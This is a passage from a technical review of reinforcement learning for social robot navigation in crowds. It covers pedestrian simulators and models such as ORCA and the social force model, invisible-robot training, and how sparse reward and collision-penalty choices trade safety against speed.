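The simulator also does not represent what happens on contact. It ends the episode as soon as two discs overlap, so a brushed sleeve and a full-speed impact both count as one collision. The collision rate, however low, does not measure how badly the remaining collisions would hurt someone. Han and colleagues offer an optional contact model in *IR-SIM* that accounts for mass and friction and estimates forces. Simulations that use a physics engine may still leave out contact. Malmir and colleagues switched off contact forces between the robot and people because those forces made the simulation unstable with 10,000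 copies running at once.

### NavIsaacLab and other richer simulators

Several newer simulators fill some of these gaps. *HEIGHT* (2024) uses a physics engine with fixed obstacles, a simulated lidar and steps of 0.1 seconds. The simulator in *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* gives the robot two depth cameras with a combined field of view of about 140 degrees, so it cannot see people behind it.

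*NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by simulating whole human bodies. It runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, a simulator that calculates forces and produces realistic camera images. NavIsaacLab includes 30 detailed scenes, such as homes, shops and stations. Each pedestrian has 24 powered joints and is controlled by two learned programs. The first generates a path for the next five seconds, based on the person's past movement, nearby people and a map. The second moves the joints to follow that path. It learned to walk, run and turn by imitating 2,848 recordings of human movement.

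More detailed bodies do not by themselves make a simulated crowd behave realistically. Because these pedestrians have to balance, they can fall over. In tests with 3 to 15 people per scene, they completed 88.7 percent of their walks, fell in 1.1 percent and collided with each other in 7.8 percent. When the social force model chose the paths instead, they completed 74.2 percent and collided with each other in 17.2 percent. The joint controller also had trouble with unusual movements, and followed only 64.6 percent of the recordings closely enough to meet the researchers' standard.

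They also take much more computing. With 64 pedestrians and no robot, one graphics card simulated about 175 person-steps per second in total. At that rate, CrowdNav++'s 20 million training steps, each with 20 people, would take about 26 days. Malmir and colleagues used the same NVIDIA platform but represented people as cylinders, and collected 800 million robot steps in about nine hours.

Xia and colleagues trained a camera-based policy in NavIsaacLab and ran it without further tuning on a real robot, which navigated around people in a school corridor and a crowded lobby. These were two demonstrations with no policy from a simpler simulator for comparison, so it is unclear how much the added realism helped.

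## Simulated pedestrians that follow fixed rules

The simulated pedestrians in CrowdNav and CrowdNav++ are fixed-policy agents, meaning that each one applies the same formula at every step throughout training and testing. The robot's policy adapts to whatever behaviour the formula produces, including habits that no real person has. Most research on this problem uses one of two formulas, ORCA or the social force model. Researchers also have to decide whether the pedestrians react to the robot, and that decision can change the robot's score more than the choice of formula.

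### How ORCA chooses a velocity

Van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha published ORCA in 2011 in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance*. Kabir and Mysorewala trace it to the velocity obstacle, an older method for finding which velocities would lead to a collision.

Take two agents, A and B, represented as discs whose radii add up to r. Let p be B's position relative to A, and v be A's velocity relative to B. If neither changes velocity, B's position relative to A after t seconds is p − vt. They will collide within a time window of τ seconds if

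|p − vt| < r for some t between 0 and τ

The relative velocities that satisfy this condition form a cone that opens from A towards B. The tip of the cone is missing because two agents approaching each other very slowly would not meet within the window.

If v lies inside this region, ORCA finds u, the smallest change that brings v to the edge. Each agent is responsible for half of it. A's new velocity must satisfy

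(new velocity − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

where v_A is A's current velocity and n is the direction pointing straight out of the region at the nearest edge. In words, A must change its velocity by at least half of u in the direction that leads out of danger. B applies the mirror image of this condition, so the two swerve to opposite sides without communicating. If v is already safe, the same formula limits how far each agent may drift towards the dangerous region.

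Each condition divides the possible velocities with a straight line and permits those on one side. With five neighbours, A has five lines. A considers only velocities on the permitted side of every line and within its top speed, and takes the one nearest its preferred velocity, which usually points straight at its goal.

In a dense crowd, the lines may leave no permitted velocity. ORCA then picks the velocity that breaks the conditions least, which is often close to standing still. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* attributes the freezing of ORCA robots to this loss of permitted velocities.

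### A head-on meeting

Suppose A and B are 4 metres apart and walking straight at each other at 1 metre per second each. Their combined radius is 0.6 metres and the time window is five seconds. They are closing at 2 metres per second and would touch after 1.7 seconds. The sine of the angle between the cone's centre line and its side is 0.6/4, or 0.15, so the smallest change that escapes the cone is

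2 × 0.15 = 0.30 metres per second

Nearly all of this change is sideways. Each agent contributes 0.15 metres per second, and they pass with their centres 0.6 metres apart, which is just enough to avoid a collision.

Now suppose B is reading a phone and keeps walking straight. If A makes its half of the change once and then holds its new velocity, the centres pass 0.30 metres apart and the two collide.

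A has further chances to avoid B because it recalculates at every step, each time making half of the change still needed. If it recalculates every quarter of a second, the centres pass almost exactly 0.6 metres apart, so A brushes against B or barely misses. If they are only 2 metres apart when A starts to react, A cannot change course enough in time, and they collide because their centres pass only about 0.56 metres apart. An ORCA robot can therefore avoid one inattentive person if it has enough time and space, but it often lacks both in a crowd of such people.

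### The social force model

The social force model is older and works quite differently. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed in 1995 that people walk as if forces were acting on them. These forces stand for a person's motives, and nothing physically pushes anyone. In the version they simulated, a pedestrian's acceleration is

(desired velocity − current velocity) / 0.5 seconds + pushes away from people and walls

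The full model also includes random variation and attractions, such as to friends or shop windows. Desired speeds average 1.34 metres per second, and anything outside a 200-degree field of view has half the normal effect.

The push from another person fades exponentially with distance. With Helbing and Molnár's settings, someone standing still d metres ahead produces a push of 7e^(−d/0.3) metres per second squared, or about 0.25 at one metre and 1.3 at half a metre. If these pushes stayed constant, they would eventually change the walker's velocity by 0.12 and 0.66 metres per second, respectively.

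For a moving person, the formula replaces the distance d with a measure that accounts for the space they are about to step into. For example, someone three metres away who is approaching head-on at 1.34 metres per second is treated as if they were 0.98 metres away.

Helbing and Molnár tested whether these rules would reproduce patterns seen in real crowds. People walking in opposite directions along a simulated walkway sorted themselves into lanes, about four of them on a walkway 10 metres wide. At a narrow door, one group streamed through until pressure from the group on the other side stopped it and reversed the flow. The researchers intended the model partly for planning stations and shopping areas. Reproducing these crowd patterns does not show that the model can predict how one person will react to a nearby robot.

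ORCA predicts collisions and rules out the velocities that would cause them. The social force model does not predict collisions, and a strong enough pull towards the goal can overcome the push away from a person. In ORCA, each agent also makes exactly half of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision. Social forces are not shared equally in this way, and *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation* points out that they do not obey Newton's law of equal and opposite reactions. One person may make a wide detour around another who barely responds, for instance because the second person is facing away.

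Yao and colleagues compared paths generated by the two models and found that ORCA pedestrians turned more sharply and came closer to each other. Van Der Meer and colleagues use a newer version of the social force model that also tracks which way each person is facing.

### ORCA as pedestrian, robot and teacher

Papers on crowd navigation use ORCA in three ways, and Li and Garcke use it in all three. It moves their 20 pedestrians, steers a baseline robot, and provides about 3,000 demonstration trips for the first stage of training. ORCA can perform poorly as a robot controller even when ORCA pedestrians avoid each other well, because the pedestrians all follow the same rule, while the robot may be surrounded by people who do not reciprocate.

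Chen and colleagues tested how much a robot's results depend on whether simulated pedestrians react to it. They ran 500 test trips with pedestrians who ignored the robot and 500 with pedestrians who treated it as another pedestrian. The ORCA robot succeeded in 43 percent of trips when people ignored it and collided in the other 57 percent. When people reacted, it succeeded in 99 percent and never collided. The researchers also gave the robot an extra 0.1 metres of clearance in the second test, so the pedestrians' reactions may not explain the whole improvement. In that test, ORCA averaged 12.3 seconds per trip, compared with 10.6 for the learned policy SARL.

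Learned policies benefited from cooperative pedestrians too. CADRL's collision rate was 22 percent when people ignored the robot and 3 percent when they reacted.

ORCA's success rate as a robot varies widely between papers:

| Test | Do pedestrians react to the robot? | ORCA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, people crossing a circle | No | 43% |
| Chen and colleagues, people crossing a circle | Yes | 99% |
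| Liu and colleagues, crowd with varied sizes, speeds and changing goals | No | 69.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, uniform crowd | No | 78.0% |
| Yao and colleagues, ORCA pedestrians | No | 67.8% |
| Yao and colleagues, social-force pedestrians | Not stated | 92.6% |
| Li and Garcke, walled floor | No | 47.0% |
| *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, 11 people in a small arena | Not stated | 95.2% |
| *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, 21 people in a small arena | Not stated | 74.8% |

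ORCA's success rate is low on the walled floor because Li and Garcke count leaving the 12-metre square as a collision there. On the open floor, they found that ORCA succeeded in 69 percent of trips, but 31.8 percent of those successful trips had left the square. Excluding them lowers the success rate to 47 percent.

The ORCA robot's success rate was high in the small arena even though 11 people in a square of 3 by 3 metres make a crowd almost nine times as dense as the one in CrowdNav++. No straight trip across that arena can be longer than 4.2 metres, so the robot has less distance in which to fail. It also received everyone's exact position and velocity, which the learned policies in the same test did not. With 21 people, its success rate fell to 74.8 percent, and it spent more of its time frozen. A robot steered by the social force model did much worse in the same arena, with success rates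 of 42.6 percent with 11 people and 29.0 percent with 21.

Comparisons with ORCA therefore need care. The best policy in the main test by Yao and colleagues succeeded on 96.9 percent of trips, 29 percentage points more than ORCA. That is a real advantage in that setting, but the setting breaks ORCA's assumption that people will do their half of the avoiding. Liu and colleagues show an example in which their ORCA robot collides for this reason.

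### Why researchers make the robot invisible

In the invisible robot setting, pedestrians avoid each other but walk as if the robot were not there. Chen and colleagues introduced it in CrowdNav as a clean test of whether a policy could anticipate a crowd's movements without influencing them. They considered the visible setting more realistic.

Liu and colleagues gave a different reason for making pedestrians ignore the robot when they trained DS-RNN in 2020. A robot that trains among people who always step aside could learn to drive straight at its goal and force everyone out of the way. It would arrive quickly, collect the reward for arrival and rarely incur the collision penalty, because the pedestrians would avoid it. If pedestrians ignore the robot, it can earn a high reward only by avoiding them itself.

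Later work follows the same reasoning. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) makes the robot invisible to simulated people during training, a setting it calls "ghost mode", and visible during evaluation so that they can react to it. Van Der Meer and colleagues also train with an invisible robot and test with a visible one.

Yao and colleagues tested the reasoning directly. They trained their policy, which limits how far the robot may intrude on the space around people, three times among pedestrians who ignored the robot and three times among pedestrians who yielded to it. They then tested every trained policy on 1,250 trips in each setting. The average collision rates were:

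| Pedestrians in training | Collisions when test pedestrians ignore the robot | Collisions when test pedestrians yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the robot | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Yielded to the robot | 49.5% | 0.9% |

The policies trained among yielding pedestrians had a success rate of 99.1 percent when tested with such pedestrians, but they collided on almost half of their trips among pedestrians who ignored the robot. A test with only yielding pedestrians would not have revealed this problem. The limit on intrusions evidently did not prevent it, possibly because pedestrians who step aside keep the robot from intruding on them.

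Policies trained among pedestrians who ignored the robot did well in both settings. Yao and colleagues were surprised that these policies even had fewer collisions among yielding pedestrians than the policies trained with yielding pedestrians, about 3 against 35 in 3,750 trips. This difference is less certain because it is smaller and because the collision rate of the policies trained with yielding pedestrians varied considerably between training runs.

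The experiment covers only one training method and one rule for pedestrians. In its simulated crowds, either everyone reacts to the robot or no one does, although Yao and colleagues expect real crowds to contain a mixture, including people looking at their phones. The results are strong evidence against training only with pedestrians who yield, but they do not show that training with a crowd in which everyone ignores the robot works best.

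### Changing the pedestrians after training

A policy may also depend on how its training pedestrians walk. ORCA pedestrians tend to walk in straight lines when nobody is near, which makes them easy to predict. In the uniform crowd of Liu and colleagues, a policy that assumed everyone would keep their current velocity succeeded on 94 percent of trips, the same as one with a neural network that could forecast curved paths. In the more varied crowd, the network raised success from 87 to 89 percent. The researchers attribute the small differences to the pedestrians' straight paths. A benchmark with such pedestrians is therefore a weak test of the value of better forecasts.

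Yao and colleagues changed the crowd in three ways without retraining the robots. In one test, a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. In another, all pedestrians followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, people were in tight groups. The table gives success rates for four of the robots they tested. "Plain reinforcement learning" is a version of their own policy without uncertainty estimates or a limit on intrusions.

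| Robot | Original crowd | Some people rushing | Social-force pedestrians | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.8% | 60.3% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% | 73.2% | 92.5% | 81.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 74.2% | 95.7% | 71.1% |
| Full system | 96.9% | 87.2% | 99.0% | 94.1% |

Every robot did worse when pedestrians rushed. The full system handled them best, but it still collided on 12.8 percent of its trips, up from 2.9 percent. The robot trained with plain reinforcement learning collided on more than a quarter of its trips.

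All four robots did better among social-force pedestrians than in their original crowd, which for the learned policies was the one they had trained in. The social-force pedestrians kept more distance from each other and turned less sharply, which probably left wider gaps and made their movements easier to anticipate. ORCA gained about 25 points, far more than the learned policies. Its gain would be easier to explain if these pedestrians also reacted to the robot, but Yao and colleagues do not say whether they did. Because an unfamiliar crowd can be easier than the original one, a high score in this test is weak evidence that a policy can cope with unfamiliar people.

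Among groups, plain reinforcement learning lost more than 21 points, while the full system lost fewer than three. CrowdNav++ averaged 81.8 percent, but its three training runs had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so someone who trained it only once could have concluded that it handles groups either well or badly. A robot steered by the social force model collided on 97 percent of its trips among groups, whereas in the original crowd it mostly ran out of time.

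### Is a crowd that ignores the robot realistic?

The invisible robot setting is unrealistic because most people avoid walking into robots they can see. Liu and colleagues concede that their assumption "does not hold" and call for future work to include mutual influence. Li and Garcke also acknowledge that their simulated pedestrians do not fully capture real interactions.

A robot that never expects cooperation may waste time. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that continued learning after it left the simulator. Before this training, it tried to cross in front of pedestrians who were not paying attention, and collided. Afterwards it waited for them to pass, which made its trips longer. Among cooperative people, it could have taken the shorter route in front of them. Yao and colleagues compare the two kinds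 of training only by success and collision rates, so their results do not show how much time the more cautious policies lost.

Simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot may also discourage it from braking, because they can walk into it even after it has stopped. Malmir and colleagues suspected that this happened in their own simulator.

The invisible robot setting causes a more basic problem in dense crowds, because its pedestrians do not respond to the robot, like the crowd in Trautman and Krause's argument about freezing. Crowds at the density of CrowdNav++ usually have gaps, so training can still succeed. At several times that density, a robot may need people to make room, and it cannot learn to negotiate with pedestrians that never respond.

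The visible setting is not realistic either. ORCA pedestrians who can see the robot do half of the avoiding, exactly as they do with each other. The survey *Simulators for Mobile Social Robots* (2022) found that the pedestrian simulators it reviewed did not model how people change their behaviour around a robot, for instance because it is a novelty. Nearly all of them also used a single formula for everyone in the scene. In the block-building experiment by Stratton and colleagues, people contributed almost nothing on average to avoiding the robot. For slow robots among people busy with a task, simulated pedestrians who ignore the robot may be more realistic than ones who do half of the avoiding.

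*SocNavBench* (2021), a test system that replays recorded pedestrians, justifies using people who don't react to the robot on grounds of courtesy. It assumes that people prefer the paths they took with no robot present, and that a considerate robot should not make them leave those paths. Any collision with a replayed person therefore counts against the robot, even if the real person would have stepped aside. This is a reasonable standard for politeness in a thin crowd, but it is too strict for a busy corridor, where people constantly make small adjustments for each other.

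Recordings of real pedestrians can also replace formulas in training. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extracted pedestrians' paths from videos filmed by people walking through cities. The 33.8 hours of usable video yielded 6,075 training episodes of up to 20 seconds each. The simulated robot moves freely, while the pedestrians repeat their recorded movements and never respond to it.

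The researchers compared this with training among two kinds of reacting pedestrians, one based on the social force model and the other on a learned predictor called Trajectron++. The policy trained on recordings did best overall when tested with all three kinds of pedestrian. It also succeeded in 81.2 percent of trips in Arena, a separate simulator, compared with 75.0 percent for the strongest competing method, and in 19 of 20 trials on a real robot. Training with varied, realistic walking seems to have helped the robot more than training with pedestrians that react in a simplified way.

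Replayed pedestrians may be more cooperative than they seem, though, because the people in the videos could see the person holding the camera and had probably made room. Wang and colleagues start the robot within two metres of the camera holder's position and place its goal near a later point on the same route. A robot that stays close to that route may therefore benefit from space that people had cleared for the camera holder.

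A compromise is to mix the two kinds of pedestrian. In *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation*, 80 percent of people ignore the robot and 20 percent react to it, to keep the robot from learning to push through while giving it some experience of people who respond. Its scenes contain only two to four people, so if the simulator decides separately for each person, about half of the scenes with three people contain nobody who reacts. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* varies the proportions and tests each policy on 250 scenes at low, medium and high levels of interaction. Such tests can show at what mix a policy begins to fail, but finding the right proportions for a real building requires observing the people in it.

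Malmir and colleagues use social-force pedestrians that sometimes stop at random and react only partly to the robot. They list their results beside those of earlier systems tested with a robot that was invisible to the pedestrians, but warn that the numbers are not directly comparable.

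## Sparse rewards and the price they put on a collision

The simulated crowd decides which situations a robot practises in, and the reward decides what it learns to do in them. Most work on CrowdNav uses a reward that first appeared with CADRL in 2016 and that Chen and colleagues adopted for SARL. At each step, the robot receives one of four amounts:

| What happened during the step | Reward |
|---|---|
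| The robot collided with someone | −0.25 |
| The gap d to the nearest person fell below 0.2 metres | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reached its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The gap d is the smallest distance between the edge of the robot's disc and the edge of anyone else's during the step. The second row is a mild penalty for crowding people, which is 0.1 when the discs almost touch, 0.05 at a gap of 10 centimetres and zero at 20. The CADRL paper by Chen and colleagues prints this term as −0.1 − d/2, which would penalise a gap of 19 centimetres more than one of 1 centimetre. This is presumably a misprint, since later papers have a plus sign.

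The reward is sparse because it is zero at almost every step. SARL's average trip of about 10.5 seconds contains 42 steps, and a robot that stays at least 20 centimetres from everyone receives 41 zeros and then a 1. When pedestrians ignored the robot, Chen and colleagues removed the crowding penalty, so that only arrival and collision counted. Running out of time earns 0, the same as never setting off. Nothing in the table penalises a slow trip, so only the discount factor favours a faster one.

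These values are still in use, and Zhou and colleagues adopted all four in 2025. The arithmetic below shows that −0.25 is a weak penalty, although they call it strong.

### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

An untrained robot moves more or less at random, so it covers little ground. If it travels at 1 metre per second and picks a new random direction every quarter of a second, its typical distance from the start after n steps is 0.25 × √n metres. That is about 3.5 metres after the 200 steps that a 50-second time limit allows. Drifting 8 metres would typically take more than 1,000 steps, and to reach a goal at that distance the robot would also have to drift in the right direction without hitting anyone.

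Until the robot first reaches its goal, it has received only zero or negative rewards and has no evidence that reaching the goal is rewarded. The best behaviour it can learn from that experience is whatever keeps it away from people, which may mean hardly moving.

Once collisions and arrivals do occur, the training algorithm has to determine which actions caused them. A robot may enter a closing gap two seconds before it hits someone, and by the last step no action can prevent the collision. When PPO scores an action, it gives less weight to later results. With Li and Garcke's settings, each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.99 × 0.95. The collision therefore has full weight in the score of the final action, 61 percent in that of the decision two seconds earlier, and 29 percent in that of a decision five seconds earlier. This imbalance corrects itself as the critic learns which positions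 tend to precede a collision, because its estimate then drops at the moment of the mistake, but the critic needs data from many collisions to learn this.

Some researchers give the robot more practice at these moments. *SEA-Nav* (2026), a method for four-legged robots, often restarts the simulation about two seconds before a collision, so the robot can retry the decision without travelling the whole route again. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues let a robot continue after its first collision and ended the trip only at the second. They still treated each collision as final when calculating values, so rewards earned afterwards could not offset the penalty. In an unfamiliar simulated layout, where any collision counted as failure, the average success rate over ten training runs rose from 74 to 80 percent. These robots were avoiding fixed obstacles. A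 pedestrian keeps walking after a collision, so the second attempt would be a different problem.

Collisions also become rarer as the policy improves. At a collision rate of 1 percent, 500 training trips contain about 5 collisions, and chance alone could easily make it 1 or 10. For n trips and a collision probability p, the relative error in the measured rate is

√((1 − p) / (np))

or 44 percent in this case. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 10,000 trips. At a collision rate of 0.1 percent it takes about 100,000. The whole reinforcement-learning stage for SARL lasted 10,000 trips. Its training data did contain more collisions than the finished policy would have had, since the robot was still choosing a tenth of its actions at random at the end, but many of those extra collisions came from the random moves and not from the policy's own misjudgements.

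*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the same difficulty for self-driving cars. When only a tiny part of each training batch is relevant to safety, the estimate of how to change the policy is still correct on average, but it varies so much between batches that it can steer training in the wrong direction.

The remaining collisions also have little effect on the average return. If a policy arrives in 10.5 seconds and collides on 1 percent of its trips, about five seconds in, eliminating every collision would raise the average return by about 0.005 with SARL's discount factor of 0.9 per second. Arriving a seventh of a second earlier would raise it by the same amount.

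### How much risk the reward makes worthwhile

The break-even collision probability is the probability of collision at which a risky choice and a safer one have the same expected reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated these probabilities for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and called them indifference points. The same calculation works for a robot among pedestrians.

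Let R be the reward for arriving and C the size of the collision penalty. Suppose the robot has one way to the goal, on which it will collide with probability p, and that its only alternative is never to arrive, which is worth 0. Without discounting, the two choices are equal when

(1 − p)R − pC = 0, so p = R / (R + C)

For R = 1 and C = 0.25, the break-even probability is 80 percent. A robot that hit someone on four trips out of five and arrived on the fifth would score the same as one that stayed parked. If each trip is 8 metres long and collisions happen halfway, the robot averages one collision every 6 metres.

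For example, ORCA hit someone on 57 percent of its trips in one test by Chen and colleagues, yet its average return was +0.054. A robot that never moved would have scored 0, as long as nobody walked into it.

Small penalties for collisions are common in driving research too. Knox and colleagues could calculate indifference points for nine published reward functions. Seven of them gave a higher score to a car that drove halfway and crashed than to one that stayed parked. A crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States would have been acceptable even under the strictest of the nine.

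A robot can usually reach its goal safely by waiting or going around, so the more typical choice is between a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one. If the risky route takes T₁ steps, the safe one T₂ steps, and a collision would happen at step T꜀, the two are equal when

(1 − p)Rγ^T₁ − pCγ^T꜀ = Rγ^T₂

which gives

p = R(γ^T₁ − γ^T₂) / (Rγ^T₁ + Cγ^T꜀)

Suppose the risky route takes 8 seconds, the safe one 10, and a collision would come after 4. In steps of a quarter of a second, these are 32, 40 and 16 steps. With γ at 0.99 per step, arriving is worth 0.725 by the risky route and 0.669 by the safe one, and a collision costs 0.25 × 0.851, or 0.213. The break-even probability is therefore

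(0.725 − 0.669) / (0.725 + 0.213) ≈ 6 percent

A policy that maximised this reward would take a 5 percent chance of hitting someone in order to arrive two seconds sooner. SARL's own discount factor is steeper, at 0.9 per second or about 0.974 per step, and makes an even larger risk worthwhile:

| Cost of the safe choice | Break-even risk, γ = 0.99 per step | Break-even risk, γ = 0.9 per second |
|---|---|---|
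| 1 second | 3% | 7% |
| 2 seconds | 6% | 14% |
| 10 seconds | 26% | 47% |
| Never arriving | 77% | 72% |

The figures in the last row are slightly below 80 percent because the goal reward comes later than the collision and is therefore discounted more. The risks are highest in the densest crowds, where waiting takes longest.

The discount factor affects the break-even risk more than the collision penalty does. With no penalty, a collision would still end the trip before the robot got its goal reward, and the break-even risk for saving two seconds would be 7.7 percent. The penalty of 0.25 lowers it only to 6.0 percent. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers it to 0.6 percent, and with no discounting it would be zero, because the goal reward would then be worth the same whenever the robot arrived. But without discounting, the robot would have no incentive to hurry, and training would have to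 link actions to results over much longer periods.

The scores reflect the preference for speed. In the test where pedestrians reacted to the robot, ORCA had no collisions and an average return of 0.284. CADRL collided on 3 percent of its trips but averaged 0.291, and a policy with a recurrent network collided on 2 percent and averaged 0.299. CADRL arrived about 1.5 seconds sooner than ORCA on average, which raised its return by roughly three times as much as its collisions lowered it.

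These calculations describe what the reward favours, and a trained policy may behave differently. SARL had no collisions in 500 trips among people who ignored it, although its reward made large risks worthwhile. It seems to have found routes that were both fast and safe, in which case taking risks would not have increased its reward. Training can also produce behaviour that the reward discourages. Malmir and colleagues retrained eight policies with a reward for forward motion and a penalty for timeouts, and six of them stood still when the room was empty.

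In simple situations, though, learned behaviour can follow the reward closely. Early in CADRL's training, two agents in a test scene passed each other with a gap of 0.4 metres. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 0.2 metres, exactly the distance below which the reward penalises crowding.

### Why a larger penalty is no simple cure

The obvious remedy is a larger collision penalty, and some later rewards use one. Van Der Meer and colleagues give 1 for reaching the goal and deduct 0.5 for hitting a person, but only 0.05 for hitting an obstacle. In CrowdNav++, Liu and colleagues give 10 for reaching the goal and deduct 20 for a collision. The table shows the effect of different penalties in the example with the two-second detour, with γ at 0.99. Its last column uses the undiscounted formula and assumes that every trip without a collision succeeds.

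| Penalty as a multiple of the goal reward | Break-even risk for saving 2 seconds | Collision rate above which standing still scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (CrowdNav) | 6.0% | 80% |
| 0.5 (Van Der Meer and colleagues) | 4.9% | 67% |
| 1 (Wang and colleagues) | 3.6% | 50% |
| 2 (Liu and colleagues) | 2.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 65 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The three named variants also pay the robot for progress towards its goal, which these figures leave out.

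The collision penalty must be about 65 times the goal reward to bring the break-even risk down to 0.1 percent, or about 124 times with SARL's discount factor. Even then, a robot that faced such a choice on every trip could hit someone once in a thousand trips without lowering its score.

A penalty of that size strongly favors standing still early in training. A robot that collides on more than about 1.5 percent of its trips scores less than one that never moves, even if it reaches the goal on all the others. If it often runs out of time and reaches the goal on only a tenth of its trips, it breaks even at a collision rate of about 0.15 percent. Few policies start near that rate. The full system of Yao and colleagues collided on 2.9 percent of its trips after training, so its average score would have been negative with this penalty.

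Standing still is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would score better. Moving would improve the score only once the robot could navigate well, which it cannot learn to do without moving. *Trajectory First* (2025) deliberately produced this effect in a simulated button-pressing task by greatly increasing the collision penalty. An existing learning method then produced policies that never touched the button. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* advises against relying on large collision penalties in dense crowds because they can encourage freezing.

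Penalising the robot for running out of time makes standing still less attractive, but it also makes risking a collision more attractive. If the penalties for a timeout and a collision are equal, a robot that expects to time out loses nothing by driving into the crowd, even if a collision is certain. Malmir and colleagues penalised the two equally, and they think this helps to explain both their low timeout rate and their robot's collisions. They recommend limiting collisions with a separate constraint instead of a reward weight.

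Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can leave a learner stuck, but argue that the true severity of a crash does not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting training with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its proper value. In the table above, a robot that collides on 20 percent of its trips can still learn with a penalty of 2. It should be colliding on fewer than 9 percent before the penalty reaches 10, and on fewer than 1.5 percent before it reaches 65. The last stage is the hardest, because by then collisions are too rare to provide much information. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting with a policy that is already fairly good.

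A larger penalty may also fail to make a robot keep its distance. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense but whose usual positions it could learn. The reward penalised contact with the pillars but not closeness to them. Since every gap scored the same, the arm learned to pass within about a centimetre of the pillars, and it hit them when Hao made them thicker. With the thickest pillars, it reached its target without a collision in 9.5 percent of trials. This rate was 8.8 percent with a penalty 25 times larger and 18 percent with one 50 times larger. Only one or two of the ten training runs at each setting produced a safe margin. With a reward that also penalised closeness, the rate was 89.4 percent.

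A mobile robot that can detect people has more information than this arm, and Hao tried only two larger penalties. But CrowdNav's reward has the same underlying weakness. It does not change with distance beyond 20 centimetres, so a robot learns to keep a wider gap only if narrower ones have led to collisions often enough in training.

### Starting from ORCA demonstrations

Many systems avoid the exploration problem by first learning from examples. A robot controlled by ORCA reaches its goal on a good share of its trips, so a learner that starts from those trips sees the goal reward from the start.

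Chen and colleagues trained CADRL's network on about 20,000 moments from 500 ORCA trips. It learned to estimate how soon the agent would arrive from each one, not to copy ORCA's movements. This training took less than ten minutes. The agent then picked whichever velocity led to the most promising position. Even before any reinforcement learning, it reached its goal sooner than ORCA in some test scenes. The examples showed how long trips take but not how heavily to penalize a collision. SARL used 3,000 demonstration trips.

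Li and Garcke also used about 3,000 ORCA trips, but their diffusion policy did copy ORCA's movements. At each moment of a trip, they recorded what the robot observed and the next five velocities that ORCA chose. They added random noise to these velocities and trained the network to predict the noise, which a diffusion policy must do to turn noise into actions. They then trained the policy with reinforcement learning for about 12 million steps. They used demonstrations because they considered it too difficult for a diffusion policy to learn both to remove noise and to navigate from scratch in a crowd. Sparsity was not the main reason, since their reward is largely the denser one from CrowdNav++.

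A robot that first learns by imitating ORCA may keep some of ORCA's faults, such as relying on people to do half of the avoiding. Because of this concern, Liu and colleagues trained DS-RNN without demonstrations.

Li and Garcke's results suggest that long reinforcement learning can remove most of the behavior a policy learns from ORCA. On the walled floor, the finished diffusion policy succeeded far more often than ORCA and took 10.9 seconds on average, against ORCA's 21.3. But it got in people's way more, with an intrusion time ratio of 6.8 percent, about five times ORCA's 1.35 percent.

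The diffusion policy may have kept ORCA's habit of leaving the square. On the floor without walls, 31.8 percent of ORCA's successful trips left the square, compared with 19.8 percent of the diffusion policy's and 16.1 percent of those by CrowdNav++, which had no demonstrations. This is weak evidence, because the last two figures are close and the two policies differ in other ways. Training a version of the diffusion policy without demonstrations would have separated the effect of ORCA's examples from that of the policy itself, but Li and Garcke did not do this.

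Demonstrations can also keep a robot from learning to stand still. In the button-pressing task, *Trajectory First* searched for successful movements and then started learning from them. All of its policies still pressed the button despite the excessive penalty, although their scores fell.

With a penalty of 65 times the goal reward, the same approach would work only if the demonstrator collided on fewer than about 1.5 percent of its trips. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, ORCA met this standard only among pedestrians who reacted to the robot. A policy that then trains in such a crowd may be unprepared for people who do not make way, as the experiment by Yao and colleagues showed.

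## Adding intermediate rewards

Demonstrations are one way to get a robot past the stage at which it almost never receives a reward. Another is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards before the trip ends. Yao and colleagues give their robot 10 points for reaching its goal and deduct 20 for a collision. At every step they also add a progress reward of

2 × (previous distance to the goal − new distance to the goal)

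with both distances in metres. A robot driving straight at its goal at 1 metre per second earns 0.5 points every quarter of a second, and one driving straight away from it loses as much. Even an untrained robot moving at random therefore gets feedback at almost every step.

In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same goal reward and collision penalty but give 4 points per metre of progress and deduct 0.025 at every step to discourage slow trips. *SNAP* (2026) combines a progress reward with a reward for being close to the goal when the episode ends. The second reward doesn't depend on the route, so the robot is free to explore on the way.

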